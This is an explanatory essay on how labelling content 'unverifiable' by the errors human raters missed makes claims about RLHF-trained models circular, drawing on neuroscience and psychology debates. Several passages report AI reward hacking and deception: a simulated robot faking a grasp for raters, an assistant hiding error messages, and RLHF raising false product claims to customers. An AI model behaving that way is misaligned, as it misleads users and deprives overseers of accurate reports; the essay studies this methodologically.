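# Circularity in defining unverifiable content by the errors human raters missed

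## The claim about where errors fall, and two ways to define unverifiable

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgements of what the models write. These people, called raters, work under set conditions of time, tools and expertise. Raters overlook errors, and many researchers suspect that training on their approval leaves a model erring most on content that raters cannot verify. The suspicion is plausible, but no evidence could contradict it if "unverifiable" means little more than "where the raters missed the errors", as it sometimes does.

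### How approval becomes a reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then show raters alternative outputs, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices. The reward model gives each output a score r, and is usually fitted so that the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

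By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program computes by checking the answer. They use human preferences mainly for qualities that are hard to quantify.

Correctness affects the reward only to the extent that raters notice it. The score is a stand-in for what developers want. According to Lambert, when training optimizes hard for a stand-in, real quality tends to improve for a while and then decline, while the score keeps rising. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. Raters compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

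*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. The rater sees only part of an episode, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever episode looks better under that belief. If G is an episode's true value and G_obs is the value the rater would expect from the visible part, standard RLHF maximises the average of G_obs. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will rate a hidden failure above a reported one. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same view, a model that is optimal by G_obs but not by G must inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice true value to make a good impression, or both. The discrepancy disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly, a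 case they call unrealistic.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of guessing a fact correctly. Raters give an answer 1 point if they notice no error, 0 if they notice one, and 0.6 if it says "I don't know". If they catch nine errors in ten, a guess earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average, less than admitting ignorance. If they catch only one in ten, a guess earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which is more. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage guessing where raters catch most errors and encourage it where they miss most of them.

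### The concentration claim

The concentration claim is that a model makes errors more often in content raters cannot check than in content they can. People who work on AI safety have made versions of this claim. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the mistakes of AI research agents to be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports a related impression from using AIs daily.

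Testing the claim requires knowing which statements are wrong, including the errors the raters missed. This calls for a gold label, a verdict on correctness from a stronger check than the rater had. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created gold labels for multiple-choice questions about long texts. Several people answered each question after reading the whole text with no time limit, and the label was the majority vote of their answers and the question writer's own. For computer programs, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, count code as correct only if it passes a full suite of tests. Their training set-up had serious bugs, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, but the bugs don't affect this definition of correctness.

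Gold labels can also be wrong. When Pang and colleagues gave new readers a sample of the questions, again without a time limit, the majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. From here on, "error" means an answer that differs from the gold label.

Researchers would read a confirmed concentration claim as a sign that training has rewarded misleading output, since the arithmetic above predicts that pattern, but the pattern could also arise because content that is hard for a rater to check is often hard for a model to get right. An obscure date in an archive, for example, is tedious to look up and probably appears rarely in a model's training text. Errors could therefore concentrate in such content even if no rater had ever judged the model's output. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF helps, because difficulty alone should produce much the same pattern both times.

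Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made a comparison of this kind in a simulated shop where customers see only prices and have to ask the assistant about everything else. They measured how often the assistant told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. After RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, this rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the assistant's own information showed otherwise, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information. Difficulty cannot easily explain the first rise, since the assistant already had the right answer. But customers could not check any of the features, so the experiment had no checkable content for comparison. The result is good evidence that misstatements rose where customers could not check, but it does not show whether they would have risen less where customers could check, which the concentration claim also requires.

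### What a rater can check

The verifiability of a piece of content is how likely a rater, under stated conditions, would be to detect an error in it if there were one. A correct sentence therefore also has a verifiability, which is the chance that the rater would have noticed if it had been wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question about a 200-page inspection report on a river barrier, and its answer quotes the chief engineer as writing "the eastern gate will not last another winter". A rater with three minutes and no copy of the report can judge only whether an engineer might plausibly write that, so an invented quotation would probably pass. With a searchable copy, the same rater could check the quotation in seconds. With a paper copy and no index, three minutes would be too short, but an afternoon would be enough. Whether the same quotation can be verified therefore depends on the rater,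 the time and the tools, and calling it "unverifiable" without specifying them is incomplete.

The kind of error also matters. A search exposes an invented quotation, but it may not reveal that a real quotation comes from a passage about a gate the city has since replaced. To notice that, someone has to read the text around the quotation and perhaps know the barrier.

To measure the effect of time alone, Pang and colleagues had five people answer each question with 40 seconds' access to the text and 5 more seconds to choose, in addition to the readers who had no time limit. Most of the hurried readers chose wrongly on 49.9% of the questions. The majority vote of new readers without a time limit was right on 89.1% of those questions. Answering a question is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's answer, but both groups had the same texts and questions, and only the readers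 and conditions differed.

Tools can have an equally large effect. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases do much the same for code that is tedious to read. Without such help, checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. However, a tool does not always make checking more accurate. In the experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factual with the help of an AI assistant that supplied search results and quotations from websites. The researchers recognised beforehand that the assistant might make the raters less accurate, because it was less accurate than they were on those sentences.

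### Two ways to label the same answer

Suppose the answer about the river barrier contains five claims. The rater has three minutes, a calculator and the report's two-page summary. An engineer with time to read the whole report provides the gold label.

An ex post label of "unverifiable" depends on which errors the rater missed. Someone compares the ratings with the gold labels and marks the claims with missed errors as unverifiable. All other claims count as verifiable by default.

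An ex ante measure is one that researchers set before anyone examines the errors it is meant to explain. Here it could be a written rule that a claim is checkable if someone can settle it within three minutes using the summary or simple arithmetic.

| Claim in the answer | Gold label | Rater | Ex post label | Ex ante measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection took place in 2021 (in the summary) | correct | accepts | verifiable | checkable |
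| Three of the seven gates failed (the summary has four) | wrong | rejects | verifiable | checkable |
| Repairing three gates at $4 million each would cost $14 million | wrong | accepts | unverifiable | checkable |
| The chief engineer's remark about the eastern gate (page 140) | correct | accepts | verifiable | not checkable |
| Corrosion caused the failures, rather than faulty design (an appendix) | wrong | accepts | unverifiable | not checkable |

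Under the ex post label, both unverifiable claims are wrong, compared with one of the other three, so the claim that errors concentrate in unverifiable content looks true. Under the ex ante measure, one of the two uncheckable claims is wrong, compared with two of the three checkable ones, so the concentration claim looks false for this answer. The model's text, the rater's verdicts and the engineer's findings are the same in both cases. Five claims can't establish anything about a real model, but the example does show that a correct claim can never receive the ex post label.

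The third claim also shows a weakness in the rule. The rule counts the sum as checkable, but the rater, perhaps pressed for time, accepted it. If raters often miss errors in sums, the rule is a poor guide to what they detect, no matter how early someone wrote it.

A measure is ex ante if it is independent of the errors under study, so it can still be based on people's mistakes. Pang and colleagues, for example, call a question hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. A later study of a model's answers to those questions can use this measure of difficulty because the model's errors did not shape it.

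### Error rate, miss rate and errors left over

Much confusion about the concentration claim comes from mixing up three quantities. The error rate is the share of items in a given kind of content that are wrong, whether or not raters notice. The miss rate is the share of those errors that raters accept as correct. Wen and colleagues call this the human false positive rate. The number of missed errors, which are the errors left after rating, is the number of items times the error rate times the miss rate.

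Imagine a model that makes 200 claims, which researchers have sorted in advance into two equal groups.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| Errors | 20 | 10 |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Errors raters miss | 2 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 80% |

This model errs half as often in uncheckable content as in checkable content, so the concentration claim is false of it. But the raters removed eighteen of the twenty errors in checkable content, so eight of the ten errors that survive rating are in uncheckable content. A reviewer who collected only the surviving errors could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model errs mainly in uncheckable content.

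The eight surviving errors may be what matters most to a user who receives only what raters have approved. But they are misleading evidence about what training did to the model unless the error rates are also known. If the content was sorted well, a high miss rate in the uncheckable group is expected, because the group consists of content in which raters detect errors poorly.

Strictly, the claim that errors concentrate in unverifiable content compares error rates, so the content must be sorted in a way that allows the claim to turn out false. In practice, some people compare error rates across content sorted beforehand, some count the errors that raters missed, and some use those missed errors to decide which content was unverifiable.

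## When the definition alone makes the claim true

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and the raters accept 40 of those errors as correct. The error rate, e, is 10% and the miss rate, m, is 40%. Suppose also that both the errors and the misses fall at random, so no claim is harder to check than any other. The concentration claim is false of this model, because it has no class of uncheckable content in which errors could concentrate. A researcher who uses the missed errors to decide what was unverifiable will still find apparent support for the claim. The amount of support depends on whether the researcher labels single claims, passages, kinds of content, or questions that two versions of a model answer.

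### Single claims

Let U mean "the rater missed an error in this claim", and let the researcher call every such claim unverifiable. A missed error is an error, so

P(error | U) = 1.

All 40 claims labelled unverifiable are wrong, because the label is defined as the errors that raters missed. The other 960 claims include the 60 errors that raters caught, so 6.25% of them are wrong. Errors therefore seem to be sixteen times as frequent in unverifiable content as elsewhere, even though the errors in this example were scattered at random.

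The same calculation works for any error rate and miss rate. Among unlabelled claims, the share that is wrong is e(1 − m)/(1 − em), which puts the gap between the two groups at

1 − e(1 − m)/(1 − em) = (1 − e)/(1 − em).

The denominator is at most 1, so the gap is at least 1 − e. If a model errs on 10% of its claims and the raters miss at least one error, the gap is at least 90 percentage points, however well the raters do. If they miss only one of 100 errors in 1,000 claims, the error rate is 100% for that one claim and 9.9% for the rest. A better model looks worse by this measure, because an error rate of 1% makes the gap at least 99 points.

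Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls an analysis circular if it tests a hypothesis in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts the hypothesis because of that test. When the labels apply to single claims, the test always accepts the hypothesis, and the data can only determine how many claims get the label. Here 4% of them do, which is a good measure of how many errors the raters miss but doesn't show where the model tends to err.

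### Passages

Labelling whole passages looks fairer because a labelled passage can contain correct claims as well as wrong ones. Suppose the 1,000 claims are split into 100 passages of ten, and the researcher calls a passage unverifiable if raters missed at least one error in it. Chance alone then produces the following result.

1. Any one claim is a missed error with probability em = 0.04, and is something else with probability 0.96.
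2. A passage escapes the label only if none of its ten claims is a missed error. The probability of that is 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.665. On average 66.5 passages go unlabelled and 33.5 get the label, and those 33.5 contain 335 claims.
3. All 40 missed errors are in the labelled passages, by definition. The other 295 claims there are like any claims that are not missed errors, so 6.25% of them are wrong, which adds about 18.4 errors.
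4. The labelled passages therefore contain 58.4 errors in 335 claims, an error rate of 17.4%. The unlabelled passages have only caught errors, at a rate of 6.25%.

The labelling alone makes the error rate in "unverifiable" passages nearly three times the rate elsewhere. The size of this difference also depends on how the researcher divides the text. Labelled passages would have an error rate of 54% if each passage contained two claims and 10.6% if each contained fifty, while unlabelled passages would stay at 6.25% in both cases. Two researchers could report very different degrees of concentration from the same ratings because one worked with sentences and the other with pages.

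When the label applies to whole passages rather than single claims, the result depends partly on the data. If each missed error were in a passage that was otherwise correct, 40 passages would get the label and have an error rate of 10%. The other 60 passages would contain the 60 caught errors, which is also 10%, so the gap would disappear. The gap could not reverse, because every labelled passage has at least one error among its ten claims, so the labelled group's error rate can never fall below 10%, which is this model's average. In general, for passages of k claims, the labelled group can have a lower error rate than average only if the model's error rate is above 1/k.

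Equal error rates are thus the wrong benchmark for such a result. Rubinov describes how studies come to accept empty hypotheses by testing them against a "strawman", a rival explanation that leaves out something already known. Here the researcher already knows that the label puts every missed error into one group. This model would give 17% against 6% even with no concentration, so only a larger gap would need explaining.

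Even a larger gap might have nothing to do with how well raters check. Suppose half the passages cover a difficult subject, on which the model errs 15% of the time, and half an easy one, on which it errs 5% of the time. Raters check both equally well, missing 40% of the errors in each. About 46% of the difficult passages will contain a missed error, compared with 18% of the easy ones, so 72% of the labelled passages will be on the difficult subject. Difficult passages are labelled more often only because the model makes more errors on them, so it would be a mistake to explain those errors by saying the passages are hard to verify.

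### Kinds of content

A researcher can also sort claims into kinds first, then use the ratings to decide which kind is unverifiable. Suppose 500 of the claims are sums and 500 are quotations from long documents. The model gets 10% of each kind wrong, but raters miss 20% of the errors in sums and 60% of those in quotations.

| | Sums | Quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Errors | 50 | 50 |
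| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Missed errors | 10 | 30 |
| Share of all errors | 50% | 50% |
| Share of missed errors | 25% | 75% |

If n is the number of claims of a given kind, that kind's share of the missed errors is

n × e × m, divided by the sum of n × e × m over all kinds.

For quotations this is 500 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 30, divided by 10 + 30, or 75%.

Suppose the researcher calls quotations unverifiable because of their high miss rate. If the two kinds of content are equal in size and error rate, this definition guarantees that missed errors are concentrated in unverifiable content. The claim that errors in general are concentrated there is false, because the model errs equally often in both kinds. This claim remains open to evidence because it is about the error rate e, and the label uses only the miss rate m.

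The two statements can even lead to opposite conclusions, as in the earlier example of 200 claims. With the miss rates in this table and equal numbers of claims of each kind, most of the missed errors are in quotations unless the error rate in quotations is less than a third of the rate in sums.

The number of claims of each kind also affects which kind gets the label. With 900 sums and 100 quotations, and the original error and miss rates, raters would miss 18 errors in sums and 6 in quotations. Anyone who defined the unverifiable kind as the one with the most missed errors would call sums unverifiable, even though raters catch four in five of the errors in sums.

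Chance can also exaggerate the difference in miss rates. Suppose raters have the same true miss rate of 40% for both kinds of content, and each kind has 50 errors. The observed miss rates will still differ by about 8 percentage points on average. If a researcher labels the kind with the higher rate "unverifiable" and then reports that raters do worse on unverifiable content, that difference comes from how the label was assigned. Comparing error rates mostly avoids this problem if the label depends on miss rates, because the share of errors that raters miss depends very little on how many errors there were. If the label depends on the number of missed errors, a kind that happens to have more errors is more likely to get it, which in this example adds a spurious difference of about one percentage point to the error rates.

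### Before and after training

Comparing the same model before and after RLHF helps separate the effects of training from the difficulty of the content. But the comparison can become circular again if researchers choose the questions based on which errors raters missed in one version's answers.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after training. It gets 100 wrong each time, and raters miss 40% of the errors each time. A researcher calls a question unverifiable if raters missed the trained model's error on it, which gives 40 questions, and then checks the earlier model's answers to those 40. The trained model is wrong on all of them by definition. If the two versions err independently, the earlier model is wrong on 10% of them, or four. Training seems to have raised the error rate on unverifiable questions from 10% to 100%, even though the model's overall error rate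 and the share of errors that raters miss are unchanged.

Two versions of one model would not err independently. If the earlier one is wrong on, say, 60% of the questions that the trained one gets wrong, it fails on 24 of the 40, and the error rate appears to rise from 60% to 100%. In general, if the earlier model is wrong on a share q of the labelled questions, the spurious rise is 1 − q, which disappears only if the earlier model is wrong on all of them. Even then, if raters miss errors at random, the miss rate would seem to rise from 40% to 100%, because the researcher kept only the trained model's errors that raters had missed.

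If the researcher instead selects the 40 questions on which raters missed the *earlier* model's error, training seems to have cut the error rate from 100% to 60%, even though the two sets of answers are the same.

The size of q for real models is uncertain, but related models clearly share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models are both wrong, random errors would lead them to the same wrong option a third of the time. Two models from Meta, one built on the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Models agreed more when they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give q. They suggest that a model and its trained successor would share many errors, and that the spurious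 rise would usually be well below 90 points. At q = 0.9 it would still be 10 points, which researchers could easily report as a real effect.

Something similar happens when researchers build a hard test by discarding the questions that are easy for one model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a procedure that removes the questions that simple classifiers usually get right when working from a chosen model's internal representations. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. All the models did worse, but scores fell disproportionately for those that shared a base with the filtering model. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter, so the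 remaining questions were hard partly because of which model had selected them.

Phang and colleagues also found that the procedure kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. Labels based on missed errors can have the same problem, because they pick out cases where the rater and the gold label disagree, and sometimes the rater is right. Suppose the gold label wrongly marks nine of the 900 correct claims in the first example as errors, and the raters rightly accept all nine. The researcher will then count 49 missed errors instead of 40. The nine mistaken gold labels affect fewer than 1% of all claims but 18% of those labeled "unverifiable".

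*Progress or Regress?* (2024) examined the opposite selection, collecting the test problems that a model failed before several rounds of self-improvement and solved afterwards. This selection guarantees an improvement from 0% to 100%. Given enough tries, the original model also solved nearly all of these problems at least once. That is a lenient standard, because a model that is right one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries. But the result shows that failing a problem once was poor evidence that the problem had been beyond the model.

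Wen and colleagues avoided this circularity in their before-and-after comparison by computing the miss rate only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. This selection treats the two versions alike and ignores which answers the raters accepted, so the two miss rates should have been about equal if training had changed nothing. In one of their experiments with questions about long texts, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The bugs in their training set-up are relevant to what caused that rise, but the selection of questions did not produce it. Because the comparison leaves out every question that only one version got wrong, it measures how often raters miss the model's errors and cannot show whether the model errs more often in one kind of content than in another.

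### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued for years about this fault, which they call circular analysis or "double dipping". It means using the same data to choose what to examine and then to measure it. A functional MRI scan records activity in about 100,000 small blocks of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually report on a few that look interesting. The best-known warning is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues.

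The researchers began with real brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the data, they selected voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the judgement being made with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results.

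When the voxels were chosen without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify which judgement people were making, but it still identified the kind of object about 75% of the time. The circular analysis had made a real effect and an imaginary one look equally strong.

A second demonstration shows that careful statistics at the selection stage do not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain with a region of 100 voxels that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in conditions C and D. They located the region by looking for voxels more active in A than in D, with a strict correction for the number of places searched, and found it in roughly the right place. They then used the same data to test whether the region was more active in A than in B. Because there was no true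 difference, a sound test at the usual 5% threshold should have produced a false positive in about five of 100 runs. This test produced one in 20 of the 100 runs, because the selection had included voxels at the edges of the region whose readings in condition A were high by chance and excluded those whose readings were low by chance.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019), by Makin and Orban de Xivry, describes an even closer counterpart to comparing a model before and after training. Researchers measure how fast a group of neurons fires before and after an intervention and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by their initial activity and find that those that began low have risen and those that began high have fallen, which looks like two opposite responses. Noise alone would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high or low first reading is likely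 to be followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the same way, if questions are chosen because one version of a model did badly on them, the other version will tend to do better on them.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (about 14%) gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the circular analysis was sometimes incidental to the main point and the distortion may often have been small. Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, judged that the practice was still continuing. Rubinov estimates that a related fault, in which a supposed discovery only restates what researchers already know, has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over about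 a decade.

Researchers agree less about how much damage the practice does. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five researchers with differing views, including Kriegeskorte and Lindquist, answered the same questions. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that nobody should draw statistical inferences from circular analyses. They disagreed about whether papers should ever print circular estimates, even with a warning. One of the five, Thomas Nichols, pointed out that the bias in an estimated effect shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise.

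That reassurance does not apply to labels on single claims. All the labelled claims are wrong by definition, whether the model's errors are concentrated or scattered at random, so a stronger true effect cannot make the estimate reliable. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis "completely circular" only when the data have no influence on the result, and they consider this rarer than partial distortion. Labels on passages, and on questions chosen by the trained model's missed errors, cause partial distortion.

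Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues accept selecting data when the selection criterion is statistically independent of the result, assuming there is no real effect, and otherwise recommend using separate data for selection and analysis. Independence can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. If condition B has fewer measurements than condition A, its average is noisier, and choosing voxels with a high total for A and B will favour those where B was high by luck. Miss rates have the same problem. If raters miss 40% of errors everywhere, a kind of content with only five errors still has about a 9% chance of showing a miss rate of 80% or more, while a kind with 100 errors has almost no chance of this. A researcher who ranks many kinds of content by miss rate will therefore tend to find the kinds with the fewest errors at the top.

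*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows the same fault in research on language models. It examines automatic scores that researchers validate against a proxy label, such as whether certain words appear in an answer. On a question-answering task, Weon and Kang computed both the score and the label from the same opening stretch of text and varied only its length. They measured agreement on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the first 50 characters, the score's agreement with the proxy label was 0.184 higher than its agreement with actual correctness, which was no better than chance. With 120 characters or more, the difference was at most 0.045. The validation looked most convincing where the score did not predict correctness, because the score and the label were computed from the same few words. Likewise, an "unverifiable" label derived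 from the errors raters missed is not independent of those errors.

### The four labels compared

The figures in this table come from the worked examples, in which errors and misses fall at random within each kind of content.

| What the researcher calls unverifiable | What the label guarantees | What it inflates | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in which raters missed an error | Every labelled claim is wrong | The gap in error rates, which is at least 1 − e | Nothing about where errors fall; only the number of missed errors is open |
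| Each passage in which raters missed an error | Every labelled passage contains an error | The error rate in labelled passages: 17.4% against 6.25% elsewhere, by chance alone | That labelled passages contain more errors than chance would put there |
| The kind of content with the higher miss rate | Raters missed a larger share of its errors; if sizes and error rates are equal, it also has more of the missed errors | The difference in miss rates: about 8 points when there is no true difference | That the model errs more often in this kind of content |
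| Each question on which raters missed the trained model's error | The trained model is wrong on every labelled question | The rise since the earlier model: 40 points if the earlier model fails on 60% of these questions | That training raised the error rate or the miss rate over all questions |

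## Whether a concept may be identified by its effects

A defender of ex post labels can reply that people often recognise things by their effects before they can describe them in any other way. Sailors used magnets without knowing what made them magnetic, and a doctor may call a substance poisonous because it made people ill. In the same way, the defender can say, we may call content hard to check because people failed to find the errors in it. Psychologists argued in the 1940s about whether rewards could be defined by their effects, and biologists have had the same argument about fitness.

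### The law of effect

Edward Thorndike's law of effect is a theory of how animals and people learn. If a response to a situation brings satisfaction, the animal becomes more likely to respond that way in the same situation again. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour rather than feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep.

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, pointed out that a critic could reduce the law to "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought the parody was probably unfair but took the danger of circularity seriously. If experimenters can tell that an outcome satisfies an animal only by watching the animal learn, they can't use the satisfaction to explain the learning.

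In Thorndike's experiments on punishment, people guessed at arbitrary answers and heard "Right" or "Wrong" after each guess. Hearing "Wrong" did little to stop them repeating an answer, and Thorndike concluded that punishment does not weaken a response. But nobody had established that "Wrong" annoyed anyone, and Postman observed that people may not care whether an arbitrary guess is right. Thorndike's group also found that people repeated answers more often after a meaningless signal, such as a click, than after "Wrong". This could mean that "Wrong" did weaken the response. The group suggested instead that people had treated the click as a reward, which Postman considered close to assuming the conclusion.

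Postman accepted that the law of effect could be a useful research tool if it equated satisfaction with pleasure or relief from tension, as long as researchers defined satisfaction independently of the learning. Unverifiability likewise needs a definition that is independent of raters' errors. If the only sign that a claim was unverifiable is that a rater missed the error in it, its unverifiability does not explain the miss.

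### Meehl's steps

Three years later, Meehl replied in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* that "circular" has two meanings. A definition is circular if it explains a term using other terms that depend on it, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Meehl roughly defined a reinforcer, the later name for a satisfier, as a stimulus that strengthens the response just before it. This definition is not circular, because someone with no idea of a reinforcer can still see that a rat has begun to turn right more often. Meehl also knew of no responsible theorist who had used a circular proof to argue for the law. Psychologists on both sides were still running experiments to settle whether the law was true.

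Meehl admitted that a theorist could still keep the law from ever failing. Something always follows a response, if only the feeling of having moved, so whenever a response grew stronger, the theorist could call whatever followed it a reinforcer. Meehl proposed spelling out the law so that readers could tell its definitions from its claims about the world.

Imagine a Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure and is watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but in the end it almost always turns right. A right turn twists the rat's body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also leads to a box made of knotty wood and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one and finds that only the seeds matter. From there the argument has eight steps:

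1. *Testable claim.* If a rat finds sunflower seeds after turning right in the maze, it will turn right more often.
2. *Definition.* A stimulus that strengthens a response in this way is a reinforcer.
3. *Definition.* A response is learnable if experience of any sort can strengthen it, as opposed to surgery, drugs or growing up.
4. *Testable claim.* Rats can learn to press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper, among other things.
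5. *Testable claim.* Sunflower seeds can strengthen those responses too and, in general, every response that a rat can learn.
6. *Definition.* A stimulus that strengthens every learnable response is a trans-situational reinforcer.
7. *Testable claim.* All reinforcers are trans-situational. Meehl calls this the Weak Law of Effect.
8. *Testable claim.* All learning that strengthens a response involves a trans-situational reinforcer. This is the Strong Law of Effect.

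The definitions settle how to use the words, but they don't guarantee that any reinforcer exists. To refute the Weak Law, an experimenter would have to find a stimulus that can strengthen one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. The definition of "learnable" doesn't mention reinforcers because, without a separate test of what rats can learn, a defender of the law could dismiss every failure by saying that the response was unlearnable.

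Meehl allowed for some exceptions. For example, a very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry fresh liver across a room for food, because it will eat the liver first. The Strong Law is harder to test, and Meehl conceded that it would be difficult to design an experiment to refute it as long as the law did not mention amounts or times.

The steps also answer Postman's complaint about explanation. Once experimenters have found that seeds reinforce one response, they can use the seeds to explain why a rat learned another response. Meehl compares this to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side. The explanation is not deep, but it could be false, since there might be no spring.

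### Replies to Meehl

A later objection is that trans-situationality has no bearing on circularity. Meehl's own distinctions support this objection. The definition of a reinforcer was not circular even before anyone tried the seeds with levers and chains, and the claim about right turns could already have been false. If the definition had been circular, further experiments would not have fixed it.

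The objection is correct about the logic, but the further experiments still answer the complaint that "reinforcer" merely renames the result that led someone to use the word. The same complaint applies to the label "unverifiable." When a rater misses an error they might well have caught, calling the claim unverifiable adds nothing unless the label also predicts whether raters will miss other errors.

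Paniagua (1985), in *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement*, took the opposite view to Meehl. Paniagua argued that the definition is inherently circular because it is relational, but that this is not a problem, since physics, genetics and economics also have relational concepts. Even if this makes the definition acceptable, a statement that follows from it is still not a discovery.

The dispute has continued over the related idea of "response strength". In *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, de Haan and Simon (2024) say the term is harmless as another name for the probability of a response. The reasoning becomes circular when researchers treat strength as a hidden cause of behaviour and the behaviour is their only evidence for it. De Haan and Simon discuss a statistical model that treats strength as a single factor behind several measures of behaviour. The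 overall response rate matched this factor perfectly, so it is doubtful that the factor added anything to the rate. "Verifiability" carries the same risk, because it describes how raters perform without explaining why.

### Fitness as a propensity

Critics of Darwin have long made a similar charge against the "survival of the fittest". If "fitter" means "leaves more offspring", the principle is that organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

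The most widely accepted answer among philosophers of biology is that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that an organism may or may not show. Roffé and Ginnobili, in *Optimality Models and the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, trace this answer to papers by Brandon in 1978 and by Mills and Beatty in 1979. On this account, an organism's fitness is its ability to survive and reproduce in a given environment, not the number of offspring it actually has. A strong, healthy bird that dies in a storm before it breeds can still have been fit, just as a glass that never breaks can be fragile.

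Alexander Rosenberg objected that this only moves the problem. In a play by Molière, doctors explain that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleep. If biologists can detect a propensity to reproduce only by counting offspring, their explanation seems no better than the doctors'.

Brandon and Beatty accepted that fitness must differ in meaning from actual reproductive success and must also be measurable without counting offspring. Roffé and Ginnobili illustrate this with a coin. Someone can infer from a long series of tosses that the coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. But a physicist could also predict the same chance from how the coin's weight is distributed, without tossing it.

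For fitness, Brandon and Beatty looked to models of how an animal would behave if it were well adapted. In one such model, C. S. Holling used the shape of a praying mantis's forelegs to calculate how large an insect it could hold securely. When Holling showed real mantises prey of different sizes, they tried to catch prey close to the predicted size. Roffé and Ginnobili argue that such models do not give numerical values for fitness in any simple way. The mantis model is about energy, and converting energy into fitness would require fitness to increase linearly with energy, which biologists have no general reason to expect. Roffé and Ginnobili think the models are more promising for judging which of two traits is fitter.

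Philosophers also disagree about how to express the propensity mathematically. The average number of offspring does not fully describe fitness. For example, a line in which every organism has two offspring and a line that alternates between one and three both average two, but after two generations the first has four descendants (2 × 2) and the second has three (1 × 3).

An average miss rate also doesn't show whether adding a second rater would help. Suppose each rater misses half the errors in some kind of content. If every error has an even chance of escaping each rater, two raters working independently will both miss a quarter of the errors on average. If half the errors are obvious to everyone and nobody can see the rest, two raters will still miss half.

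### Missed errors as evidence

Verifiability is a propensity. Even a correct claim has it, because raters would be more or less likely to catch an error if the claim contained one. A missed error is evidence about verifiability, just as one toss is evidence about a coin. Labeling content unverifiable because raters missed an error treats that single result as the definition, but raters can overlook an easy error when they are tired or catch a difficult one by luck.

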